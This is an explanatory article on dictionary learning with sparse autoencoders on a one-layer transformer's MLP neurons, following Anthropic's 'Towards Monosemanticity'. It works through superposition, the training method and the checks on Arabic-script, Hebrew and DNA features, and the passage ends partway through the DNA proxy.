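# Features found by dictionary learning on the MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer

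## The transformer, the autoencoder and the tests applied to each feature

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to predict what comes next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent and how the model uses them. One of its tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few reusable parts, called features. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published thousands of features from a very small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They reported that many of these features respond to one recognisable kind of text, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or the word "the" in mathematical prose. The method has since spread, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) describes sparse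 autoencoders as a popular tool in the field.

### One neuron, four kinds of text

The obvious unit to study in a neural network is the neuron, a single number that the network calculates for every piece of input. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of input. In the Anthropic team's model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. In an older image model, Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A researcher who sees a high value in such a neuron can't tell from that value alone which kind of input caused it. This would be easier with a monosemantic unit, which responds to only one kind of input, such as French text.

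The model is a one-layer transformer. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single bytes, and the model gives each token a vector of 128 numbers. An attention block then moves information from earlier tokens into each vector, so the vector for "the" in a physics paper differs from the vector for "the" in a recipe. Next comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which contains the neurons. It multiplies each vector by a matrix to get 512 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero (an operation called ReLU), multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 128 numbers, and adds these to the original vector. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the 128 numbers into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

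The neurons are the 512 numbers in the middle of the MLP layer. Earlier researchers had analysed a one-layer transformer without an MLP layer by rewriting its equations to eliminate the hidden numbers. This method doesn't work with the MLP layer's ReLU, and Bricken and colleagues call the one-layer transformer with an MLP layer, "in some sense", the "simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

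Their explanation for the polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more at nearly right angles. If each property is rare, few are present at once, so the small overlaps between directions rarely cause problems. For example, a token of Korean is hardly ever part of an HTTP request, so the two can share a neuron with little interference. Earlier experiments by the same group had shown that toy networks learn superposition during training when the useful properties are sparse in the data. For a real language model, superposition remained a hypothesis, and the dictionaries were partly a way of testing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable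 Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), a parallel study, starts from the same hypothesis.

If the superposition hypothesis holds, reading the layer means finding which few of several thousand directions are present in a given list of 512 numbers. This problem has more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many combinations fit any one list. Assuming that nearly all the unknowns are zero makes it possible to choose among them. Mathematicians study this problem as compressed sensing. Its exact form is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

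### The models and their dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The transformers differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. The team mainly studied transformer A and used transformer B for comparison. They trained sparse autoencoders of many sizes on each transformer.

| | Transformer | Sparse autoencoder |
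|---|---|---|
| Input | Tokens of text | The 512 MLP activations for one token |
| Hidden units | 512 ReLU neurons (vectors of 128 numbers before and after) | 512 to 131,072 features |
| Training data | 100 billion tokens | About 8 billion activation vectors |
| Training goal | Predict the next token | Rebuild the vector with few features active |

To train the autoencoder, the team sampled 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages, which gave 10 billion vectors. They shuffled the vectors so that each batch would mix many passages, and drew from them without repeats. Training used a little over 8 billion of them, in a million steps of 8,192 vectors each. In the team's subjective judgement, more data made the features sharper, and avoiding repeats also mattered for the results.

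A dictionary is the full set of feature directions learned in one autoencoder run, and its size is the number of features. In a feature name such as A/1/3450, the letter identifies the transformer, the middle number the dictionary run, and the last number the feature. Neurons have names such as A/neurons/489. A/0 has 512 features, as many as there are neurons; A/1 has 4,096, A/2 has 16,384, and A/5 has 131,072, or 256 for every neuron. Most of the detailed work concerns A/1. The team put the features of 90 dictionaries online with example texts for each feature, so readers can check an interpretation against passages that the team did not pick for the paper.

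### How the autoencoder finds features

Bricken and colleagues credit a precedent for this approach, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an interim report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the AI safety company Conjecture. Sharkey's team tested whether an autoencoder could recover known directions. They made artificial vectors by adding up small random selections from a fixed set of directions, twice as many as the vectors had dimensions, then trained the autoencoder on the sums alone. Its learned directions closely matched the true ones as long as the sparsity penalty stayed within a range spanning almost a factor of ten, and dictionaries up to eight times too large still recovered nearly all of them.

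Their results on a real transformer were less clear. The diagnostic plots looked so unlike the toy plots that they could not tell whether the method had worked, and Sharkey later suspected that they had trained the autoencoders for too short a time. (The Anthropic paper describes that transformer as having one layer, but the report itself says it had six.) As of late 2022, the method had passed a test on toy data, where the right answer was known, but nobody had shown that it worked on a language model.

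The Anthropic autoencoder has the same basic design. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector of 512 MLP activations for one token, and let $m$ be the number of features. An encoder computes the activation of every feature:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

A decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

And training minimises the average, over all the training vectors, of a loss with two terms:

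$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{512}\sum_{k=1}^{512}(x_k-\hat{x}_k)^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The matrix $W_e$ has one row for each feature, and $W_d$ has one column for each. Column $i$ of the decoder, written $\mathbf{d}_i$, is the direction of feature $i$ in the space of neurons. The decoder approximates the activation vector as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of these directions, $\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}_d+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$. The first term of the loss is the mean squared error of the reconstructed vector over its 512 entries. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all feature activations times a constant $\lambda$. Since ReLU keeps activations from going negative, any feature that switches on adds to the penalty, and it lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than that.

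The encoder subtracts the bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ from the input, and the decoder adds it back. The features therefore describe how a vector differs from a typical one and do not have to reconstruct the typical one each time. The bias is initialized to the geometric median of the data.

Every direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is also constrained to have length 1. Without this constraint, training could make the directions ten times longer and the activations ten times smaller, which would cut the L1 penalty by nine tenths without changing the rebuilt vector. Trenton Bricken makes the same point about autoencoders for images in his doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), and found the constraint crucial under an L1 penalty.

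### A worked example with three directions

A case small enough to do by hand shows what the penalty accomplishes. Take two neurons instead of 512, and three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0),\qquad \mathbf{d}_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \mathbf{d}_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

With the biases set to zero, the activations $(2,0,0)$ reconstruct the vector $(2,0)$ exactly. So do $(3,1,1)$, because the three directions sum to zero and adding one unit of each changes nothing. More generally, $(2+t,\,t,\,t)$ reconstructs the vector for every $t\ge 0$. All these codes have zero squared error, but the sum of their activations is $2+3t$, which is 2 for the sparse code and 5 for $(3,1,1)$. Adding the L1 penalty to the loss therefore selects $t=0$, the code that uses only one feature.

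The encoder has to find that code in a single step. Suppose its three rows equal the three directions. Multiplying them with $(2,0)$ gives 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the correct code. At $(-1,0)$, the exact sparse code is $(0,1,1)$, but the same encoder produces $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so the decoder rebuilds only half of the vector. Other encoder weights would correct the error at this point but cause one elsewhere, and no single choice is right for the whole plane. Bricken and colleagues allow the encoder to differ from the decoder, and in their trained autoencoders it does. When two features have similar directions, their encoder rows point further apart, which helps keep one feature from firing on text that matches only the other.

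"Towards Monosemanticity" describes the method as a "weak" form of dictionary learning and gives two reasons for preferring it to stronger methods that search for the best code step by step. First, an autoencoder can handle billions of vectors. Second, a more powerful search might recover structure from the activations that the transformer itself cannot read. An autoencoder with one ReLU layer has much the same form as an MLP layer, so a network of that kind could plausibly pick out whatever the autoencoder can. Choosing the autoencoder is a sensible precaution, but it shows only that the transformer could use such a feature, and experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

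The penalty can also push activations below their true values. In the discussion below Conjecture's report, a reader reduces the autoencoder to one feature that has to reconstruct the number 2, with a loss of $(2-x)^2+x$. The loss is lowest at $x=\tfrac32$, below the true value, because the penalty term $x$ grows with the activation. Sharkey expected sparse autoencoders to undershoot in the same way. Activation strengths in a dictionary are therefore better for comparing tokens than for reading off an exact quantity.

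### Dead units and the lack of a score

Some hidden units of an autoencoder stop firing during training. Training cannot correct a unit that never fires, so it stays dead and the dictionary has one feature fewer than its nominal size. Bricken and colleagues resample these units. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they look for units that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They measure the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 vectors and draw one vector for each dead unit, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss, so the vectors it reconstructs worst are the most likely to be drawn. The drawn vector, scaled to length 1, becomes the unit's new direction. The unit's encoder row points the same way but has only a fifth of the average length of the rows for units that still fire, and its encoder bias is reset to zero. The resampled unit therefore starts out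 firing weakly on inputs near one that the dictionary handles poorly, and has little effect on other inputs. Resampling causes sudden jumps in the loss, and training broke down when the team did it too often.

A low loss does not show that the features are good, because an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs very well by keeping hundreds of features active at once, and such features tend to be uninterpretable. The team looked for a single measure based on information theory but abandoned it because it did not track how interpretable the features seemed. Instead, they read the features by hand, counted how many were alive and how often each fired, checked the squared error, and ran toy problems with known answers. Training did not measure whether an individual feature was good, so they had to examine features one at a time.

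### Why the authors did not train a sparse network instead

Anthropic's researchers found that neurons can be polysemantic even in a language model without superposition. In the hope of making neurons easier to read, they tried to remove superposition by training models in which most neurons are forced to stay silent, including models in which only one neuron can fire at a time. With only one active neuron, there are no combinations of neurons and so no superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

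Bricken and colleagues explain the result with a model that has a single neuron. Four kinds of input, A, B, C and D, occur equally often and never together, and each has its own correct next token. The neuron is either on or off, so the model can make only two predictions. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token.

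If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has zero loss on that quarter of the inputs. On the other three quarters it has to divide its probability among three tokens, which gives a loss of $\ln 3$ each time, so the average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, and the average loss is lower, at $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

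The same holds with more inputs. If the neuron fires on $k$ of $n$ equally common kinds, the loss is

$$\frac{k}{n}\ln k+\frac{n-k}{n}\ln(n-k)$$

which is lowest when $k$ is half of $n$. So the most useful neuron, as far as prediction goes, divides the inputs down the middle and is about as far from monosemantic as it could be. The result depends on a shortage of neurons. With four of them, one for each kind of input, the loss would fall to zero and sharing would gain nothing. But in language the kinds of text worth telling apart far outnumber the neurons of any practical layer, so the shortage is the normal case. The example does not prove that every design for a readable network must fail. It does show that enforced sparsity is not enough under the loss that language models train on, and the team's experiments agreed with it.

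The argument does not apply to the autoencoder because its loss is squared error, not cross-entropy. Under squared error, a monosemantic code can do as well as a polysemantic one, and sometimes better. This is one reason to leave the transformer unchanged and look for the sparse description after training.

### Checking when a feature is active

The paper investigates four features of A/1 in detail: those for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). According to the paper, these were chosen because such text is easy to recognise by its characters. A feature for stories about fantasy games would be much harder to test. The four cases therefore show what the method can find, but not how typical such features are.

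Bricken and colleagues try to establish five claims for each feature. Two concern the text on which the feature is active. Specificity is how often the expected text is present when the feature is on, and sensitivity is how often the feature is on when that text is present. If a feature fires on 100 tokens, 90 of them Hebrew, in a sample with 300 Hebrew tokens, its specificity is 90 per cent and its sensitivity 30 per cent. To measure both over millions of tokens, the team uses a proxy, a computed score for how likely a string is to belong to the expected kind of text. The Pearson correlation between proxy and feature combines the two measures and also accounts for activation strength.

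*Towards Monosemanticity* puts more weight on specificity than on sensitivity, because low specificity is a sign of polysemanticity, while low sensitivity often means only that another feature covers the missing tokens. Many polysemantic neurons look clean to anyone who reads only the examples that activate them most strongly, so the specificity check has to cover weak activations too. The paper therefore breaks its counts down by activation level.

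### Checking what a feature does

The third claim is that the feature has an appropriate effect on what the model predicts. The autoencoder trains only on the 512 activations, without the matrices that turn them into a prediction. A feature might therefore reflect a pattern in the text that is present in the MLP activations but has no effect on the prediction. If a feature that fires on Hebrew also raises the probability of Hebrew characters, that agreement is separate evidence, because it was not built into the training.

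This test is the main reason for studying a model with one layer. Small models also promise fewer features to find, smaller dictionaries and cheap training on a great deal of text. But the decisive convenience is that nothing stands between the MLP layer and the output except a matrix product, a normalisation step and the unembedding, so features act almost linearly on the logits. For each feature the team calculates a row of logit weights, one for every token in the vocabulary:

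$$\mathbf{d}_i\,W_{\text{down}}\,\pi\,L\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

From the left, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction across the 512 neurons, and $W_{\text{down}}$ is the matrix that maps the neuron activations back to 128 numbers. The next two factors represent the normalisation, where $\pi$ removes the mean and $L$ is a diagonal matrix that approximates the rescaling. $W_{\text{unembed}}$ then converts the result into token scores. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the authors set each feature's median weight to zero.

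Multiplying a feature's activation by its logit weight for a token gives the approximate change in that token's score. If a feature has an activation of 5 and a logit weight of 0.4 for a token, the token's score rises by about 2, and its odds relative to a token with zero weight increase by a factor of about 7.4 ($e^2$).

Logit weights can exaggerate a feature's importance. They may be too small to matter even after multiplication by the feature's activation, the feature may fire only where other parts of the model have already made the relevant tokens very unlikely, or the linear approximation to the normalisation may be poor. The team guards against these problems with ablation, which sets the feature to zero in real text. They run a whole passage through the transformer up to the MLP layer, use the autoencoder to find the feature's activation at each token, and replace $\mathbf{x}$ by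 $\mathbf{x}-f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$. They then run the rest of the transformer and record the change in each token's log-probability. The subtraction starts from the true activations, not the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction error does not affect the result. Because no attention block follows the MLP layer, removing a feature at one token can change only the prediction of the next token.

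Pinning is the reverse of ablation. The team gives the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and holds one feature at its highest observed value while the model continues the text. If pinning the Arabic script feature makes the model write Arabic script, the feature is enough to cause the behaviour its logit weights predict. The feature would normally be off in a list of numbers, so pinning tests what it can do. Ablation on ordinary text is a better guide to what it contributes in normal use.

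These tests are easy because of a linearity that deeper models lack, a limitation Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. In a deeper model, a feature acts through further layers, and no single product of matrices sums up its effect. A one-layer model may also be more likely than a deep one to represent things as directions, so success here is weaker evidence about larger models. Bricken and colleagues took some reassurance from the fact that other researchers had already found interpretable directions in transformers with several layers.

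### Checking for a matching neuron and a matching feature

An autoencoder could produce impressive features trivially, by returning neurons that were already monosemantic. The fourth claim is that no neuron matches the feature, and the team looks for one in several ways. They search the 20 strongest examples of every neuron for the kind of text the feature responds to. They also examine the feature's direction, which would have one large coefficient and hardly any others if the feature were just a neuron. In their experience, the most reliable method is to correlate the feature's activations with those of every neuron over about 40 million tokens, then read what the best match responds to. Comparing coefficients alone sometimes missed a similar neuron, perhaps because neurons differ in how strongly they activate.

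The fifth claim is that the feature is universal, meaning that dictionary learning finds a similar one in another transformer. For each dictionary on transformer A, the team trained one on transformer B with the same settings but on the activations of different tokens. The counterpart of an A/1 feature is the B/1 feature with the highest activation correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the two features' activations over the same 40,960,000 tokens. Feature numbers don't correspond across runs, so finding the counterpart requires searching all of B/1. A close match makes it unlikely that the feature is an accident of one set of starting weights. It is less informative about the influence of the training text, because both transformers learned from the same data.

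## The Arabic and Hebrew script features

Feature A/1/3450 is active on Arabic-script text, whether in Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. Bricken and colleagues ran all five checks on it in more detail than for any other feature, then repeated them more briefly for a Hebrew feature, A/1/416. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, groups each script's letters in blocks, so a program can recognise an Arabic or Hebrew letter by its number alone.

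### How one letter becomes two tokens

In these scripts a token is often smaller than a letter. The tokenizer has whole tokens for Latin letters and for the most common characters of other scripts, but it cuts many of the remaining characters into the bytes that computers use to store them. The Arabic letter ث, for example, has the Unicode number U+062B, which is 11000101011 in binary. The standard encoding, UTF-8, divides these eleven digits into a group of five and a group of six, and puts a fixed marker in front of each group:

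$$\underbrace{110}_{\text{marker}}\,11000\qquad\underbrace{10}_{\text{marker}}\,101011$$

In hexadecimal these two bytes are `\xd8` and `\xab`, and the transformer receives them as two separate tokens.

The first byte is enough to identify the script, because all 64 code points whose encoding begins with `\xd8` lie in the Arabic block. The second byte, `\xab`, also occurs in other scripts, as in the Russian letter Ы (`\xd0\xab`). When a letter is split like this, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last token. To fire on `\xab` in Arabic but not in Russian, it has to depend on the previous token, and the attention block can supply that information.

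### How specific the feature is

The check for specificity needs a score for every token. For Arabic, the proxy is the logarithm of how much more probable a string $s$ is in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole. Bayes' rule turns this into a simpler ratio:

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)}=\log\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

The team sets $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)$ to 1 if every character of the string comes from an Arabic block, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. For a token that is only part of a character, they sample its occurrences and use the fraction that belong to Arabic letters. About 0.13 per cent of the training tokens are in Arabic script. With that fraction as $P(\text{Arabic})$ and natural logarithms, a string of Arabic letters scores about 6.6 and a string containing a Latin letter scores about −16.4. Each token gets the highest score among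 the strings that end with it, so an English word earlier in the line does not lower an Arabic word's score.

Arabic script makes up 81 per cent of the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active. The share depends heavily on how active the feature is. Dividing each share by 0.13 per cent gives the enrichment, the number of times more common Arabic is on those tokens than in the training text:

| Tokens | Share in Arabic script | Enrichment |
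|---|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% | 1 |
| Feature barely active | 25% | about 190 |
| Feature active at any strength | 81% | about 620 |
| Feature activation above 5 | 98% | about 750 |

The highest possible enrichment is about 770, for a feature that fires on nothing but Arabic.

The test is demanding because Arabic is so rare. A detector that fired on every Arabic token and on only 1 per cent of other tokens would have a specificity of just 12 per cent. If Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the text and 81 per cent of the tokens on which A/1/3450 fires, the feature fires on at most 0.16 per cent of all tokens, and at most about 3 tokens in 10,000 are false positives.

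### Why weak activations are less reliable

When the Arabic script feature is barely active, three quarters of the tokens do not count as Arabic. Bricken lists three possible reasons in his thesis, which reprints the paper as a chapter.

The proxy may be wrong for spaces and common punctuation marks, which get a low score even in the middle of an Arabic sentence because they lie outside the Arabic blocks. One of the team's examples is a newline on which the feature fires. Later work gives some reason not to count such cases as errors. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) examined larger models and found that a feature for Spanish was more active on a French or Korean noun when Spanish words came before it than when the noun stood alone. If A/1/3450 also responds to the surrounding text, it should sometimes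 fire on a newline between two lines of Arabic.

The transformer may be unable to identify Arabic reliably, because it has only one layer and split characters make the script harder to recognise. If a feature's strength reflects how likely Arabic is, given what the transformer has computed so far, weak activations should be wrong fairly often. On this account, the rise from 25 to 98 per cent suggests that the feature works properly.

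Alternatively, the autoencoder may be too small. If the transformer uses more features than the dictionary has room for, the missing ones may appear as low activations spread over many of the features the dictionary does have.

All three would make specificity rise with activation, so the rise alone cannot distinguish between them. The proxy may not be the whole explanation, because the team used the same proxy to judge the matching feature in transformer B, and that feature is more specific than A/1/3450 at activations between 0 and 1. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91.

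Counting active tokens overstates the effect of weak activations on the transformer's predictions, because weak activations move the logits less. The team therefore also plotted the activations weighted by their strength, and most of the total then comes from Arabic text. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the feature had only two levels, a weak one at 0.5 where 25 per cent of the tokens are Arabic and a strong one at 6 where 98 per cent are. For 81 per cent of all active tokens to be Arabic, about 23 per cent of the active tokens would have to be at the weak level. Weighted by strength, the Arabic share would be 96 per cent.

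### Which Arabic tokens the feature misses

In the random examples that the team inspected, A/1/3450 did not fire on five occurrences of ال ("al-"), the Arabic prefix that corresponds to "the". A different Arabic feature, A/1/3134, fired on those five. When a letter is split across tokens, A/1/3450 does not fire on the first token, such as the `\xd8` of ث, but A/1/3399 does. Another feature, A/1/1466, also responds to Arabic and related scripts. The dictionary therefore represents Arabic with a small group of features, of which A/1/3450 is the most active.

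The two halves of a letter plausibly have separate features because they call for different predictions. After `\xd8`, the next token has to be one of the 64 bytes that can complete the letter. Once the letter is complete, the next token is more likely to be a space or the start of another letter. Bricken and colleagues found chains of features that handle the pieces of Tamil and Chinese characters in a similar way.

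The gap at "al-" needs a different explanation, since "al-" is valid Arabic text. The L1 penalty could be the cause. Suppose the autoencoder has to reconstruct the vector $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$ on this token, where $\mathbf{g}$ represents Arabic in general, $\mathbf{s}$ represents what is specific to "al-", and the two are orthogonal unit vectors. With one feature for each, the activations are 1 and 1, and the penalty is proportional to 2. A single feature that points along $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$ can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. This lowers the penalty by about 30 per cent with no loss of accuracy, and it leaves the general Arabic feature inactive.

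Researchers later named this kind of gap feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a feature that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, reports that the absorbed cases can look arbitrary and that absorption is often partial, with the general feature still weakly active. The gap at "Al-" looks like absorption, but the firing pattern alone does not prove it, because the transformer might represent the prefix separately from other Arabic text. Comparing the two features' directions could test this, since under absorption the direction of A/1/3134 should contain a good part of the direction of A/1/3450. Either way, using A/1/3450 alone to detect Arabic would miss one of the most common parts of the language.

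Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the proxy (with a threshold at zero) is 0.74. To get a feeling for this number, imagine that both the feature and the proxy were simply on or off. For events as rare as these, the correlation would be close to

$$r\approx\sqrt{\text{specificity}\times\text{sensitivity}}$$

With a specificity of 0.81, a correlation of 0.74 would correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.68, so the feature would fire on roughly two in three Arabic tokens. The true sensitivity may well be different, because the real correlation also depends on how strongly the feature fires.

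The proxy itself introduces some errors here. It scores a lone byte by how often that byte belongs to Arabic letters in general, so an `\xab` that completes a Russian letter can get a positive score. When A/1/3450 correctly does not activate on that byte, the comparison counts this against the feature.

### What the feature does to the predictions

Most of the logit weights of A/1/3450 lie in a large peak around zero. This distribution excludes vocabulary entries that are extremely rare or never used. A much smaller peak far to the right consists of Arabic characters and tokens that help form them, especially `\xd8` and `\xd9`, the bytes that begin many Arabic letters. So the feature fires when an Arabic letter has just ended, and it raises the probability that another one begins.

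Ablating the feature on real text confirms this. In one example, the feature is active on every token of a short Arabic passage. Setting it to zero made the predictions worse for all of the tokens in Arabic script and better for one token, the full stop. The effects were similar but smaller in examples where the feature was about half as active. In all of these examples, the only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

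An Arabic feature can lower the probability of a full stop in an Arabic sentence even if its logit weight for the full stop is zero, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the feature has an activation of 6 and a logit weight of 0.5 for every Arabic token, so that ablating it lowers each Arabic token's logit by 3 and leaves other tokens' logits unchanged. Suppose also that, before ablation, the Arabic tokens have a total probability of 90 per cent, with `\xd9` alone at 40 per cent, and the full stop has a probability of 2 per cent.

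Ablation multiplies the weight of every Arabic token by $e^{-3}\approx0.05$. The Arabic total shrinks from 0.90 to about 0.045, while the other tokens keep their 0.10. The softmax then divides everything by the new sum, 0.145, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

| | Feature active at 6 | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| `\xd9` | 40% | 14% |
| All Arabic tokens | 90% | 31% |
| Full stop | 2% | 14% |

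The full stop gains only because its competitors lose. If the next token in the text is `\xd9`, ablation has made the prediction worse, and if it is a full stop, ablation has made it better. With an activation of 3 instead of 6, removing the feature would reduce `\xd9` from 40 to about 30 per cent, which agrees with the smaller effects that the team saw at lower activations. (The calculation ignores the rescaling in the normalisation step.)

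Ablating one Arabic feature may understate what the Arabic features do together, because the others are left intact. Deng and colleagues found a similar effect in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. In some layers, removing two French features together raised the model's loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one separately. They found no such effect on Spanish or Japanese text.

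Their broader result supports the ablation of A/1/3450. They studied two Gemma models and one Llama model in ten languages, including Arabic. For each language except English, they chose the two features whose average activation in that language most exceeded their average in the others. Removing these features harmed predictions in that language far more than in the others. Their method is harsher than the one used for A/1/3450 because it removes the activation vector's whole component along the feature's direction, even on tokens where the feature is inactive. The small effect on other languages is therefore stronger evidence of specificity than it would be with the gentler method.

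### Pinning the feature in a list of numbers

The prompt for the pinning test was `1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10`. Even a model that writes as poorly as this one should continue it with a comma and more numbers, but with A/1/3450 pinned, the transformer wrote Arabic text.

The change has to be large for this to work, because Arabic tokens are very improbable after a list of numbers. If their combined probability were one in 10,000, their scores would have to rise by about 9.2 ($\ln 9{,}999$) relative to other tokens before Arabic became as likely as everything else combined. The result is therefore evidence that the logit weights are large enough to matter, at least when the feature is at full strength.

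The pinned feature pushes the transformer towards `\xd8` or `\xd9`, but it need not complete the letter by itself. Once one of these tokens is in the text, the rest of the transformer can treat it like any other half-finished Arabic letter, and A/1/3399 is a likely candidate for helping to complete it.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this test on Llama 3.2 1B, a multilingual model with a billion parameters, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They searched about two million features and classified 540 of them as specific to one of 15 languages. Arabic was not among the languages. They generated 100 texts without a prompt while adding the features of a chosen language to the outputs of the model's MLP layers, which could shift the text towards that language. Suppressing the features instead made the model worse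 at predicting the language and had relatively little effect on the others. They changed many features in several layers at once, so their results are evidence about groups of features rather than single features like A/1/3450, which was enough on its own to shift the one-layer transformer's text.

### No neuron for Arabic

It would be hard to tell from transformer A's neurons alone that the model deals with Arabic. A search through each neuron's 20 strongest examples found only one neuron with any Arabic script, in a single example. Of that neuron's other 19 examples, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic script.

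The direction of A/1/3450 in neuron space has 27 coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1, whereas a feature that copied one neuron would have a single large coefficient. A random direction of length 1 in 512 dimensions would have about 12 such coefficients, so the feature is more concentrated than chance but still spread over many neurons. Its three largest coefficients are all negative, so the feature lowers the reconstructed activations of those neurons when it is active. Arabic text is therefore unlikely to appear among the examples that activate those three neurons most strongly.

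Even so, the positive and negative coefficients might cancel so that the feature follows a single neuron. Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for the neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature's and found A/neurons/489, which resembles the feature only slightly. It responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and Arabic is a small part of the text that activates it. The tokens with its highest logit weights include many Russian and Korean ones. Its weights for Arabic tokens lean very slightly positive, and some are negative.

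The superposition hypothesis would lead one to expect such a mixture, since a passage is rarely in Russian and Arabic at once.

### Script rather than language

Arabic, Farsi and Urdu share a script, but Arabic belongs to a different language family from the other two. The proxy tests only for script, so the figures above cannot show whether the feature is related to the Arabic language. One way to separate script from language is to write the same sentences in another alphabet.

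In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted text in Hindi and other languages into Latin letters, then identified the neurons and sparse autoencoder features in Llama and Gemma models associated with the original and converted text. They measured the overlap between the two sets as the number of shared members divided by the total number of distinct members. In Llama 3.2 1B the overlap was typically below 0.3, and for the autoencoder features it stayed low in every layer. The features for Hindi in Latin letters didn't match those for English either. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the features much less, and for languages with a distinctive script the overlap with the original features often exceeded 0.7.

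The larger models that Verma and colleagues tested could translate Hindi in Latin letters reasonably well, but the overlap was still low, so a failure to understand such text is unlikely to explain it. If models with up to 9 billion parameters separate the scripts of one language this sharply, it is not surprising that a one-layer transformer has a feature for a script that several languages share. A/1/3450 would probably not activate on Arabic in Latin letters.

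### The Hebrew feature

The Hebrew feature, A/1/416, also passes these checks, but less clearly. When strongly active, it is highly specific to Hebrew script, and the tokens that fail the proxy are mostly spaces and punctuation, as with the Arabic feature. When weakly active, it also responds to other text, especially languages in other non-Latin scripts. The proxy again tests for script, so it would count Yiddish, which uses the same letters, as Hebrew.

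The Hebrew feature, A/1/416, has a correlation of 0.55 with its proxy, compared with 0.74 for the Arabic feature. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a companion feature, A/1/1016, accounts for some of the difference. Most characters in the main Hebrew block begin with the byte `\xd7`. A/1/1016 fires on that byte and predicts the bytes that can complete the letter, so it covers many Hebrew tokens that A/1/416 misses.

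That division of labour probably doesn't fully explain the low correlation. Suppose the tokenizer split every Hebrew letter in two, and A/1/416 fired on every second half and nothing else. Its sensitivity would be one half and its specificity 1, and the formula for on-and-off features would give a correlation of about 0.71. The remaining gap must have other causes, such as the weak activations on other scripts or variation in how strongly the feature fires on Hebrew.

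The Hebrew feature's effect on predictions is clear from its logit weights. They have a second peak, as the Arabic feature's do, and here it consists of Hebrew characters and the byte tokens that help form them. The feature's correlation with its counterpart in transformer B is 0.92, slightly higher than the Arabic feature's.

Hebrew is even harder to find among the neurons. The team found no neuron with a character from the main Hebrew block among its strongest examples. The neuron that correlates best with the Hebrew feature, A/1/416, is A/neurons/489, which also came closest to the Arabic feature. The correlation is only 0.1, so the neuron accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the feature's activity.

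## The DNA feature

A single letter can identify Arabic or Hebrew script, but DNA sequences are written in ordinary capital letters: A, C, G and T, one for each of the four bases. The same letters also appear in words such as CAT and TAG. Feature A/1/2937 is active on long strings of these four letters. To test the feature, Bricken and colleagues built a proxy that compares two ways a string could have arisen, but the proxy was worse at detecting DNA than the feature.

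### How the proxy scores a string

The proxy is the logarithm of a ratio between two probabilities. The upper one is the probability of the string $s$ if every character were a random choice among A, T, C and G. The lower one is its probability if every token were a random draw from the training text, with common tokens more likely than rare ones:

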